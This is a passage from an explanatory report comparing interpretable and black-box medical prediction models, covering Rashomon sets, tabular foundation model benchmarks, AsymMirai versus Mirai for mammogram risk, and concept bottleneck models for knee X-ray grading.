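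Neither test used data from a new hospital. The pneumonia researchers split one dataset of 14,199 patients into training and test groups. The readmission researchers tested their model on 100,823 patients from a later year, which is a harder test, but these patients came from the same source as the training data. The gaps in AUC between the best models are much smaller than the typical fall when a model is used at another hospital.

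The readmission model is also much harder to read, as it has 3,956 variables and over 4,000 terms. Nobody would check that many graphs, so something like the asthma pattern could go unnoticed. Individual predictions are easier to follow because doctors can sort the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk, and often fewer than 100 matter. For one patient with an estimated 93 per cent risk of readmission, two of the largest terms were 40 earlier hospital stays and 19 stays in the past year.

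### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

In the 2019 journal paper that supplied the example of predicting arrests, Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful variables, such as age or the number of previous admissions. She argues that when such data are well prepared, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. Interpretability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model notice mistakes in the data, correct them and retrain it.

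She describes such an experience in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). She was using messy records, some from the 1880s, to find weak points in New York's power grid, and a black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data, and accuracy rose above anything the black boxes had achieved. This is her own account of one project, but it shows how comparing models on a fixed dataset can miss a benefit of readable ones, which is that they help people correct the data.

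INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a lecture by Rudin, describes a credit-scoring competition whose organisers asked participants to build black boxes and then explain them, assuming that readable models could not compete. Rudin's team matched the black boxes with scoring systems that fit on a single slide. She thinks earlier comparisons underrated simple models because the algorithms that built them were poor. For instance, a common method for growing a decision tree chooses the best test at each step without checking whether a different first test would have led to a better tree.

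Her explanation for why good simple models exist relies on what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform about equally well on a dataset. The name comes from a term that the statistician Leo Breiman took from the Japanese film. If the lowest error among the models under consideration is L, the set includes every one of them with an error of at most L + ε, where ε is a small tolerance that the researchers choose. These models can look very different from one another, and a larger set is more likely to include a simple one.

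The set tends to be larger when outcomes are noisy, meaning that patients with identical records can have different results, as often happens in medicine. Suppose a simple model and a complex one agree about 900 of 1,000 patients and make opposite predictions about the other 100. If the records fully determined the outcome and the complex model had captured the pattern, it would be right about all 100 and lead by 10 percentage points. But if the outcomes were so uncertain that its predictions for these patients were right only 55 per cent of the time, it would average 55 correct to the simple model's 45, a lead of one point. In nearly a fifth of samples of this size, the simple model would do at least as well by chance.

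Noise reduces the complex model's advantage and makes what remains harder to detect. A complex model is also more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data, which makes it perform worse on new patients. Rudin and her collaborators have proved several results showing that, under quite general conditions, simple models do as well as complex ones when there is noise.

One model in the Rashomon set may rely heavily on a variable that another doesn't need, so an explanation showing that a variable is important in one model is weak evidence that it is important in general. Rudin's group has built software that lists all the near-optimal decision trees for a dataset and lets users filter them. A clinician could, for example, keep only the trees in which asthma never lowers the predicted risk, which would be easier than repairing a tree afterwards.

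#### Where the argument runs out

A particular dataset may not have a large Rashomon set. If the outcome follows closely from a complicated combination of variables, only complicated models may predict it well. Even a large set may contain no model that a doctor would find readable. The set's size also depends on ε, the loss of accuracy allowed, and a loss that is negligible for one decision may be serious for another. In a very large dataset, researchers can detect even a small advantage of a complicated model, so noise is a weaker reason to prefer simple ones.

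The argument also takes the variables as given. An outcome may look random only because the table leaves out something important, such as a scan or a doctor's notes. A black box that reads the scan could then do better than any model of the table. Rudin limited her claim to data with meaningful variables, which excludes raw pixels and text, since a single pixel or letter means almost nothing by itself. Her group has built readable models for mammograms, but they required a different design. She told AIhub that nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what interpretability means for them. She accepts black boxes where people can check the output, for example when a program outlines an organ on a scan and a person corrects the line.

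Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, agree with Rudin's general position in favour of readable models but accept that scores simple enough to work out by hand may lose accuracy on complex data. They describe one remedy, which is to group thousands of gene measurements into known biological pathways and let the model choose which pathways to use. In a study that predicted tumour volume this way, the model was at least as accurate as alternatives such as random forests and used far fewer variables.

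### Foundation models for tables

Malinverno and colleagues had language and picture models in mind, but developers have also built foundation models for tables. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer (the type of network used in most language models) that its developers trained on millions of artificial datasets. A hospital supplies the records and outcomes of past patients, along with a new patient's record, and the network returns a prediction in one pass, without further training. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025), a paper for statisticians, quotes the developers' claim that TabPFN's second version outperformed all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 samples.

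In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a public leaderboard that can be used to check such claims against EBMs. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, which come from many fields, not only medicine. They also asked the developers of many of the models, including EBMs, how best to tune them, which should reduce the problem of unequal effort. Models receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, and a model with a 400-point lead over another should win 10 out of 11 comparisons between them.

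*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints a recent version of the leaderboard. The table below gives ratings on the 38 classification datasets, where the task is to predict a category such as "readmitted" or "not readmitted". The last column converts each rating into an expected share of wins against an EBM.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Expected wins against an EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
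| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,929 | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,845 | 97% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 89% |
| CatBoost (tuned) | Boosted trees | 1,391 | 67% |
| EBM (tuned) | Readable additive model | 1,268 | – |
| Random forest (tuned) | Many decision trees | 1,151 | 34% |
| Linear model (tuned) | Readable, straight lines only | 1,027 | 20% |

Cheng and colleagues work for a company with a competing model, but their figures for TabPFN seem reliable. They rate TabPFN-3.5 at 1,859 overall, close to the 1,866 its developers report in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

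EBMs still beat random forests more often than not, and they are not far behind boosted trees. They trail the best foundation models by much more, and that gap is fairly recent. The second version of TabPFN is rated 1,279, about level with the EBM, although this probably understates its ability because the leaderboard fills in substitute scores for datasets too large for it. The newer versions are well ahead.

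Elo ratings show how often one model beats another, but not by how much. A model that wins every time by 0.001 would have a very high rating and no practical advantage. Comparisons with boosted trees give a rough idea of the margin. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Tuned EBMs rank slightly below tuned boosted trees, so they probably trail foundation models by a few points on average, and perhaps trail the newest ones by somewhat more.

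It is unclear how much of this lead would hold in a hospital. TabArena excludes data in which the test cases come from a later period or a different group, but medical models often have to work in those conditions. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases. There, TabPFN-3.5 is expected to beat tuned CatBoost 78 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent in TabArena. This is only weak evidence that the lead shrinks under harder conditions, because the two benchmarks differ in other ways and BeyondArena does not include EBMs.

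Healthcare studies don't yet fill the gap. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scores eight models on six qualities, including interpretability and patient privacy, for iron-deficiency screening and heart-failure prediction. The ranking depends on the priorities of each use. But none of the eight is an EBM, so a hospital could not use the results to decide whether it needs a foundation model.

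The benchmarks weaken Rudin's claim as a general statement about tabular data. On average, the best black boxes now predict better than the best-known readable model, even when the variables are meaningful. The claim may still hold for particular medical problems, especially those with noisy outcomes. In the pneumonia data, even logistic regression came within 0.015 of the best AUC. A hospital could check whether the claim holds for its own problem by testing an EBM and a foundation model on its patients and then on another hospital's, which would take little effort compared with the harm a wrong choice could do.

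### Making foundation models for tables readable

Some researchers are trying to keep the accuracy of these models while making part of the calculation readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of past patients' outcomes. Suppose the network gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three past patients, and only the third died. The new patient's estimated risk of death is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, or 20 per cent. Miftachov and colleagues report that this version performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets.

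Doctors could look up the three patients and judge whether the comparison is fair. In the pneumonia case, they might have noticed that the similar patients who survived were asthmatics who had gone to intensive care. But they could not see why those patients counted as similar, because the network compares embeddings that people cannot read. The display is also useful only if a few patients have most of the weight. Miftachov and colleagues therefore measure how widely the weights are spread and let users concentrate them on fewer patients, which may reduce accuracy.

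They also describe GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model. The network that produces the curves is a black box, but the prediction comes from adding up the curves, so clinicians could check and edit them like those in the pneumonia model. Each curve covers a single variable, so GAMformer cannot represent interactions between two variables, such as the one between age and low oxygen in the earlier example.

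*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) introduces ShapPFN, which calculates each variable's contribution as part of its prediction. The contributions agree closely with those from a standard SHAP method and are more than 1,000 times faster to produce. This solves the speed problem, but a doctor still receives one number per variable, with no explanation of how the network arrived at it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines TabPFN's internal signals and finds some interpretable structure, but this is early work that a clinician could not yet use to check a prediction.

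### Rules written by language models

Another approach uses a black box to write a readable model and then leaves it out of the predictions. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, have a large language model write clinical rules as ordinary Python code. The process has four steps:

1. A program summarises the training data and picks out variables that seem to predict the outcome.
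2. The language model suggests thresholds and other medical knowledge based on what the variables mean.
3. Using both, it writes a first set of rules, such as a test for whether a patient is 65 or over with a systolic blood pressure below 90.
4. It makes small changes to the code in response to errors, and the system keeps each valid version and selects one according to its results on validation data.

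The finished program either sends each patient down a series of branches, like a decision tree, or adds up points for the conditions the patient meets. Anyone who can read simple code can follow a prediction and compare the program with earlier versions. If a hospital starts using a new test or stops recording an old measurement, the language model can revise the existing rules without starting again.

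Xu and colleagues tested the method on medical datasets including UK Biobank and MIMIC, a database of hospital records. They report that it performed about as well as leading methods overall and did best when there were few patients or outcomes were rare. Medical knowledge should help most in those conditions, because the data alone provide little guidance. These results come from the method's developers, and other groups would need to repeat them before hospitals could rely on them.

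Someone still has to check readable code carefully. A language model's training data probably includes the fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so its first draft might treat asthma as a risk. But the model's revisions are guided by its errors on the patient records, in which asthmatics survived more often than other patients. The revisions could therefore bring back the rule that pneumonia researchers found in the 1990s, which treats asthma as lowering risk. A clinician could see the rule in the code and delete it if the program were short enough to read.

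## Predicting breast cancer from mammograms with a readable final step

Additive models suit patient records but not mammograms, which are X-ray images with millions of pixels. As a compromise, Rudin's group kept the image-processing part of a successful black box and replaced the rest with a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

### Mirai and the mirroring test

The black box is Mirai, which Yala and colleagues introduced in 2021. It estimates a woman's risk of developing breast cancer over each of the next five years, rather than detecting an existing tumour. Hospitals could use the estimates to decide who needs more frequent or more detailed screening.

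A standard screening exam produces four images: one of each breast from above (the craniocaudal view) and one of each from the side at an angle (the mediolateral oblique view). *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes how Mirai processes them:

1. An image network converts each image into numbers that describe the tissue.
2. A transformer combines the numbers from all four images.
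3. Another component predicts the woman's clinical risk factors.
4. A final layer produces a risk for each of the five years.

Yala and colleagues trained Mirai on 210,819 exams from 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* reports that they later tested it on 62,185 patients at seven sites in five countries. That is far more external validation than most medical models get. Some results from other groups are modest. AuntMinnie's *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* gives a five-year AUC of 0.65 for patients in Chicago, and *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* gives a C-index (a generalised form of the AUC) of 0.63 for Mexican women.

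Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) concluded in *AsymMirai* that Mirai relies on differences between the left and right breast. They had run Mirai on public datasets that contained images of only one breast. Because Mirai needs both, they flipped each image to stand in for the missing side, and Mirai rated every exam as low risk. They then took exams that included both breasts and replaced the real pair with an image and its mirror image. The risk estimates were again consistently low, even for exams with lesions that called for follow-up.

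The test is persuasive because mirroring removes left-right differences and leaves the rest of the tissue in view. Dense breast tissue, for example, is a known risk factor that remains after mirroring, but it was not enough to produce a high estimate. But no real patient has perfectly symmetrical breasts, so the mirrored exams were unlike anything in Mirai's training data, and networks can produce odd outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Mirai may also use other information, since the test shows only that it doesn't give high estimates without left-right differences.

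In the Chicago study, Mirai's performance fell when the researchers used only images of the breast that did not develop cancer. This is consistent with Mirai relying on left-right differences, but it would also happen if Mirai detected early signs of disease in the breast that later developed cancer.

Donnelly and colleagues made this discovery by changing Mirai's inputs and watching its outputs, without having to read its calculation. They then used what they learned to design a simpler model. The pneumonia researchers could have tested the asthma entry in their neural network the same way.

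### Replacing the transformer with a subtraction

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's image network but drops the transformer and everything after it. Instead, it compares the two breasts area by area and bases its estimate of the woman's risk on the area where they differ most.

Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, write out the steps for a later version with the same structure. The image network divides each image into a grid and describes every cell with a list of numbers, or features. Call the results Z_right and Z_left. For each of the two views, the model then does the following:

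1. It subtracts one breast from the other and ignores the sign: D = |Z_right − Z_left|.
2. It slides a small window over the grid and records the largest difference in each feature within the window. Call this list of numbers M. Taking the largest value nearby makes the comparison less sensitive to small misalignments between the images.
3. It multiplies M by a table of weights, W, and combines the results into one score for the window: Δ = ‖W M‖, the square root of the sum of the squares.
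4. It keeps the highest score: p = max Δ.

The exam's risk score, R = ½ (p_CC + p_MLO), is the average of the values for the craniocaudal (CC) and mediolateral oblique (MLO) views.

This invented example uses a grid of nine cells and two features. The table lists each row's three cells from left to right, after the software has flipped one image so that the breasts line up.

| Row | Feature 1, right breast | Feature 1, left breast | Feature 1, difference | Feature 2, difference |
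|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 5 | 1, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

A window of two cells by two fits into this grid in four positions. If both features have a weight of 1, the scores are:

| Window | Largest difference, feature 1 | Largest difference, feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
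| Top right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The top-left window has the highest score, 5. If the best window in the other view scores 3, the exam's score is (5 + 3) / 2 = 4. If the image of one breast were replaced with a mirror image of the other, every difference would be zero, and so would the score. AsymMirai's design therefore guarantees the lowest possible score for a mirrored exam, whereas Mirai gave a low score only as a result of its training.

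The radiologist sees a heat map of the scores over the mammogram. A red box marks the winning window, which covers about a twenty-fifth of the image. Unlike a saliency map, this heat map shows numbers the model used to calculate its output.

### How much accuracy the simpler model lost

Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on 41,988 screening exams from 16,314 patients in the validation part of EMBED, a collection of mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta. Fewer patients had enough follow-up for the longer periods, and the five-year results include only 5,419 patients. The table gives the AUCs for all patients and for the two largest racial groups.

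| Years ahead | All: AsymMirai | All: Mirai | African American: AsymMirai | African American: Mirai | White: AsymMirai | White: Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

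The one-year figures are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence of prediction, because some cancers found within a year were probably already present at the time of the exam. AsymMirai also produces only one score per exam, which is used for all five periods, while Mirai produces a separate estimate for each.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) said in a press release that AsymMirai did "almost as well" as Mirai. Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models' performance as similar and point out that the confidence intervals overlap at every period. But overlapping intervals are a poor guide to whether the models differ here, because both scored the same patients, and a difficult sample lowers both AUCs together. The paper also reports a direct comparison that allows for this, in which the gap was very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.002 at one year and below 0.001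 after that).

The gap is therefore real in this cohort, and "similar" is too generous a description when the gap is compared with Mirai's improvement over a traditional risk model. Mirai correctly ranks 71 out of 100 pairs of patients at five years, and AsymMirai ranks 66. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* summarises an earlier comparison by Arasu and colleagues, in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and the traditional Tyrer-Cuzick model, which uses family history and other personal risk factors, had 0.61. AsymMirai's loss of 0.05 is nearly as large as that whole improvement, although the two studies used different patients.

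However, an AUC can change by the same amount for reasons unrelated to the model. Mirai's five-year AUC on the EMBED data fell from 0.76 to 0.71 when Donnelly and colleagues removed diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem.

AsymMirai also had one advantage in the comparison, because its developers trained it on other patients from EMBED, while Mirai came from a hospital in Boston. EMBED was an external test only for Mirai, so the gap between the models might be wider at a hospital new to both.

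The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai's score accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's (0.7² = 0.49). Like the mirroring test, this suggests that left-right differences are an important part of what Mirai uses. Mirai could also be using much other information, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain its estimate when the two models disagree.

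#### Weaker results for African American patients

Both models did worse for African American patients than for white patients. At five years, AsymMirai also trailed Mirai by more among African American patients (0.07) than among white patients (0.04). In the earlier test at seven sites, Mirai had performed similarly in the two groups.

Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's weakness to the image network it inherited. Only 3.75 per cent of that network's training data came from African American patients, who make up 42 per cent of the patients in EMBED. If they are right, the fault is in the part of the model that nobody can read. The researchers found the weakness with a standard check, calculating the AUC for each group. A radiologist could study the heat maps at length without noticing it.

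### The patients whose highlighted tissue stayed put

The paper's most impressive result, a three-year AUC of 0.92 compared with Mirai's 0.72, comes from 183 patients for whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive exams.

Donnelly and colleagues began with 10,001 patients who had attended more than one screening and measured how far the red box moved between visits. In 549 of them, the box moved by no more than 40 per cent of its own size, or about 20 by 24 millimetres, between at least one pair of exams. Of these 549, 183 had enough follow-up for a three-year result.

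Only five of the 549 patients developed cancer, so the AUC of 0.92 depends on at most five people, each accounting for about a fifth of the pairs or more. If the model had given one of them a low score, the AUC could have dropped by as much as 0.2. The published confidence interval, 0.86 to 0.97, looks narrow for so few cancers. The researchers also seem to have chosen the 40 per cent limit after seeing how it affected the AUC, which tends to make a result look better than it would in new patients.

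These patients may also have been easy to assess. A fair comparison would need Mirai's AUC for the same 183 people, not for the whole cohort. Donnelly and colleagues had expected a steady box to mean that AsymMirai had found abnormal tissue before a tumour formed there. In four of the five patients with cancer, the box was indeed on or next to the place where the cancer later appeared. But most of the group had breasts that changed little from year to year, and their cancer rate was 0.9 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent in EMBED as a whole.

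If the finding holds up in a larger study, its main use might be to reassure patients at very low risk. Mirai could not have provided it, since Mirai has no box to follow. The researchers tried the nearest equivalent, looking for patients whose Mirai estimates stayed steady, but this did not reliably pick out a group with better predictions.

### What the radiologist can read

AsymMirai's final steps are readable, but the image network that supplies their input, the same one Mirai uses, is not. Anyone can follow the subtraction, the choice of window and the average, and these steps pass the test that Gao and colleagues propose, because changing any of them changes the output. The display shows where the network's numbers differ most between the breasts, but not what kind of difference they reflect.

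In the invented example, the box is in the top left because both features have a weight of 1. If training had given feature 1 a weight of 2, the top-left window would score √(36 + 16), or about 7.2, and the bottom-right window would score 8, so the box would move to the bottom right. A radiologist could not say whether that was an improvement without knowing what the two features represent, and a real network has hundreds of features. A concept bottleneck, which makes a network predict named findings before its final prediction, is one attempt to address this problem.

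The location is also approximate. Each number in the grid is computed from an area of the image larger than its cell, so the tissue that produced a high score may extend beyond the box.

Still, knowing the location can be enough to catch an error. Donnelly and colleagues show three patients who did not develop cancer but whom AsymMirai rated at moderate or high risk:

- One had implants in both breasts, but one of her images left out the implant, which created a false difference. Mirai correctly rated her as low risk.
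- In another patient's exam, one breast was badly positioned. Mirai also overrated her, placing her above 84 per cent of patients.
- The last had harmless calcium deposits in both breasts. Mirai placed her above 95 per cent of patients.

A radiologist who sees the box on a positioning error has a reason to discount the score. With Mirai, the radiologist would see only a high number. The first patient is awkward for both sides of the argument, because the readable model made a mistake that Mirai avoided, but one that a person could spot.

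These examples are weak evidence against the claim that built-in interpretability is pointless. The researchers picked them to illustrate the method and did not test whether the display helps radiologists make better decisions. Some of the errors might also have simpler fixes, such as a program that checks the positioning of every image before any model scores it.

### What Mirai's image network responds to

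In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) later examined the image network that both models share, using 72,268 exams from 47,174 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. They cut the images into small square patches, passed each patch through Mirai's image network and grouped the patches for which it gave similar numbers. They then described each exam by the share of tissue in each group and used logistic regression to find which groups were associated with a higher five-year risk of cancer.

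Several of the high-risk groups made medical sense. Some contained patches of dense tissue, others lines that resembled architectural distortion (a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue), and others scattered specks of calcium. High-risk patches were also more common in patients with denser breasts.

Other high-risk groups consisted mainly of biopsy clips, the small metal markers that doctors leave in the breast after taking a tissue sample, or of markers stuck to the skin. Patients with a clip have already had something suspicious enough to investigate, so a model that responds to clips may predict well without having found anything in the tissue. This resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

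The logistic regression is a new model that replaces Mirai's transformer. The study therefore shows what the image network can distinguish, but is less informative about how much clips or calcium affect Mirai's own estimates.

The findings suggest that AsymMirai's subtraction has an advantage and a drawback. A clip is usually in only one breast, so it could produce a large left-right difference and end up in the red box, where a radiologist would recognise it at once. Density is a real risk factor, but it tends to be similar in both breasts, so the subtraction would mostly cancel it out. That could be one reason AsymMirai is less accurate than Mirai, but nobody has tested this.

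Other recent models support the idea that left-right differences carry information about future cancer. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) estimates a patient's age from each breast separately. In EMBED and a second dataset, the two estimates differed more in patients who later developed cancer than in those who never did. The model also tended to give a higher age estimate for the breast that later developed cancer, although this was statistically significant only in EMBED. The evidence is fairly thin, since the P values ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 and the age estimates were off by about five years on average in EMBED and nearly eight in the second dataset. But doctors can interpret a difference in years, unlike a difference between unnamed features.

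A model can also compare the two breasts without being readable. *MamaDino* (2026) does so inside a larger network that predicts cancer over three years. On patients similar to those in its training data, its AUCs were 0.70 to 0.75 across age groups, slightly above Mirai's. On patients from Oxford, who differed from the training patients, both models scored around 0.66 to 0.69. The medical idea of comparing the breasts is useful whether or not the rest of the model can be inspected.

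### A foundation model under both designs

If the image network limits AsymMirai's accuracy, a better one might close the gap. Ghosh and colleagues built Mammo-FM, which they describe as the first foundation model for mammography. They trained it on 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients at four US institutions, along with radiology reports. The model learned to represent an image and its own report with similar lists of numbers, and mismatched images and reports with different ones.

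They then used Mammo-FM's image network as the base for both designs, the one with a transformer and the one with a left-right comparison, and trained only the parts after it.

Both new models learned by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Ghosh and colleagues used Mirai's risk estimates for each training exam as targets. They trained the readable version both to match those estimates and to predict which patients developed cancer. The original AsymMirai had learned only from actual cancer outcomes.

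The transformer version came close to Mirai but did not beat it:

| Test data | Mirai (AUC) | Transformer design with Mammo-FM (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston University | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| RSNA competition data (US) | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Ghosh and colleagues tested the prediction of future cancer only on the Boston data. The other two datasets have no follow-up over several years, so the researchers used the one-year estimate to detect existing disease. The Vietnamese data don't record confirmed cancers, so they relied on radiologists' ratings of suspicion.

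Ghosh and colleagues report that the readable version's AUC in Boston was 26 to 36 per cent higher than the original AsymMirai's across the five years, but that the transformer version still performed better than the readable one. These results imply that the original AsymMirai did badly in Boston. On the test where the transformer version scored 0.85, the readable version must have scored less, so a gain of at least 26 per cent would put the original below 0.85 / 1.26, or about 0.67. Mirai scored 0.87 on the same test. The original AsymMirai was therefore about 0.2 behind Mirai at a hospital where it had not been trained, four times the gap in EMBED.

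This result is much more serious for the readable design than anything in the original paper. The claim of "similar performance" may have been true only for the hospital system that supplied AsymMirai's training data.

The new version narrowed the gap in Boston, but the percentage gain alone doesn't show how much of the gap remains. If the original scored close to 0.67, the new version nearly matched the transformer. If the original was close to chance, at 0.5, the new version reached only 0.63 to 0.68 and remained about 0.2 behind Mirai. Some of the improvement may also come from local training rather than from the foundation model, because Ghosh and colleagues trained their readable version on Boston patients and the original was never trained on them. Training the original design on the same patients with its old image network would separate the two effects.

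Mammo-FM might also improve the weaker results for African American patients. Black patients made up 42 per cent of the EMBED patients in its training data and had over half of the exams in the Boston dataset, but were less than 1 per cent of the much larger Mayo Clinic group.

The link to radiology reports also allows explanations in words. Ghosh and colleagues looked for features that raised the predicted risk, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a smaller number of active features. In one high-risk exam, they found a feature that responded to masses. To describe such a feature, they switched it off and checked which sentence in the patient's report then matched the image less well. This explanation is post hoc, and the method always selects a sentence, even if none describes what the feature responds to.

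Ghosh and colleagues warn that their risk models may have inherited Mirai's biases by imitating it. Another problem is that the readable version can use only differences between the breasts. If Mirai rates a patient as high risk partly because of dense tissue on both sides, the readable version has to match that rating using some left-right difference that happens to correlate with it. Its heat map would still be faithful to its own calculation, but it could lead a radiologist to examine tissue that had nothing to do with Mirai's estimate.

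## Diagnosing images through named clinical findings

A concept bottleneck is meant to name what the network found, which AsymMirai's red box does not do. The network first scores named findings and then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone, so that a doctor can see which findings mattered.

### Grading a knee X-ray in two steps

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint wears down. They had 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients. Radiologists had graded the severity of the disease and scored findings such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The researchers converted the severity grades to a scale of 0 to 3 and kept the ten findings that were common enough for a network to learn.

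Their model consists of two functions:

- ĉ = g(x) turns the X-ray, x, into ten scores, one for each finding.
- ŷ = f(ĉ) turns the ten scores into a grade.

The function f never receives the image, so the X-ray can affect the grade only through the ten scores. Nobody can interpret g, which is an ordinary image network. In the knee model, f is also a neural network, but a small one with only ten inputs, and a doctor can change one input and see how the grade changes. Other versions use a weighted sum for f.

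Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. Joint training adjusts both functions together to make this total as small as possible:

Σᵢ [ (f(g(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ (gⱼ(xᵢ) − cᵢⱼ)² ]

The first term is the squared error in the grade of knee i, whose true grade is yᵢ. The second adds up the squared errors in the findings, where cᵢⱼ is the radiologists' score for finding j. The number λ sets how much the findings count compared with the grade. In sequential training, g learns the findings first, and f then learns to grade from g's scores. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' scores and receives g's scores only after training.

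The table gives the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance from the true grade, with large errors counting for more.

| Model | Error in the grade |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also tried to recover the ten findings post hoc from the trained ordinary network, but this was less accurate, with an error of 0.68 compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck.

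This is evidence against the claim that transparent models cannot match black boxes, but knee grading is an unusually favourable task because radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade. On a second task, identifying bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model had an error rate of 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. The knee results also lack external validation because the test and training patients came from the same project.

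### Correcting a finding

Suppose f is a weighted sum of three findings (the weights and scores are invented). The model gives a knee a score of 2 for bone spurs, but a radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the score to 0.

| Finding | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
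| Joint space narrowing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hardened bone | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Grade** | | | **1.7** | **0.7** |

If the true grade is 1, the correction reduces the error from 0.7 to 0.3. With an ordinary network, the radiologist could reject the grade but could not correct the mistake behind it. Networks that predict the findings and the grade side by side could show her the same list, but changing a score would not change the grade.

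In the knee experiment, correcting just two findings reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part; the researchers simulated the corrections by substituting the radiologists' stored scores. They say that careful studies with people would be needed to show a real benefit.

The stored scores may also have made the corrections look more useful than they would be in a clinic. Radiologists had scored most of the findings only in people with at least one arthritic knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A score above zero for one of these findings therefore means that the patient had an arthritic knee at some visit, which a clinician looking at a single X-ray would not necessarily know.

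Whether corrections help depends on λ. In the invented example, the squared error is 0.49 for the grade and 4 for the bone spurs. If λ is 1, the total is 4.49, mostly from the bone spurs. If λ is 0.01, the total is 0.53, almost all from the grade, so training does little to keep the "bone spurs" score tied to bone spurs. Koh and colleagues trained a knee model with λ at 0.01 and found that replacing its scores with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

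### Leakage

Even a score that looks accurate can carry information beyond the finding it names, which is called leakage. Radiologists score bone spurs in whole steps, but g can return any number. Suppose it gives 2.0 to most knees with moderate spurs and 2.3 to those that also have a badly narrowed joint. Both scores round to 2, and the penalty for the extra 0.3 is small, but f can learn to raise the grade sharply when the score is 2.3. A radiologist would then attribute the high grade to the spurs when it was actually due to the narrowing.

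In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in the same knee data by training models limited to one finding. For comparison, they measured how well the radiologists' true score for that finding predicted the grade. A model that used the finding as intended should not predict the grade much better than that score does.

| Source of the scores | Error with one finding (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
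|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

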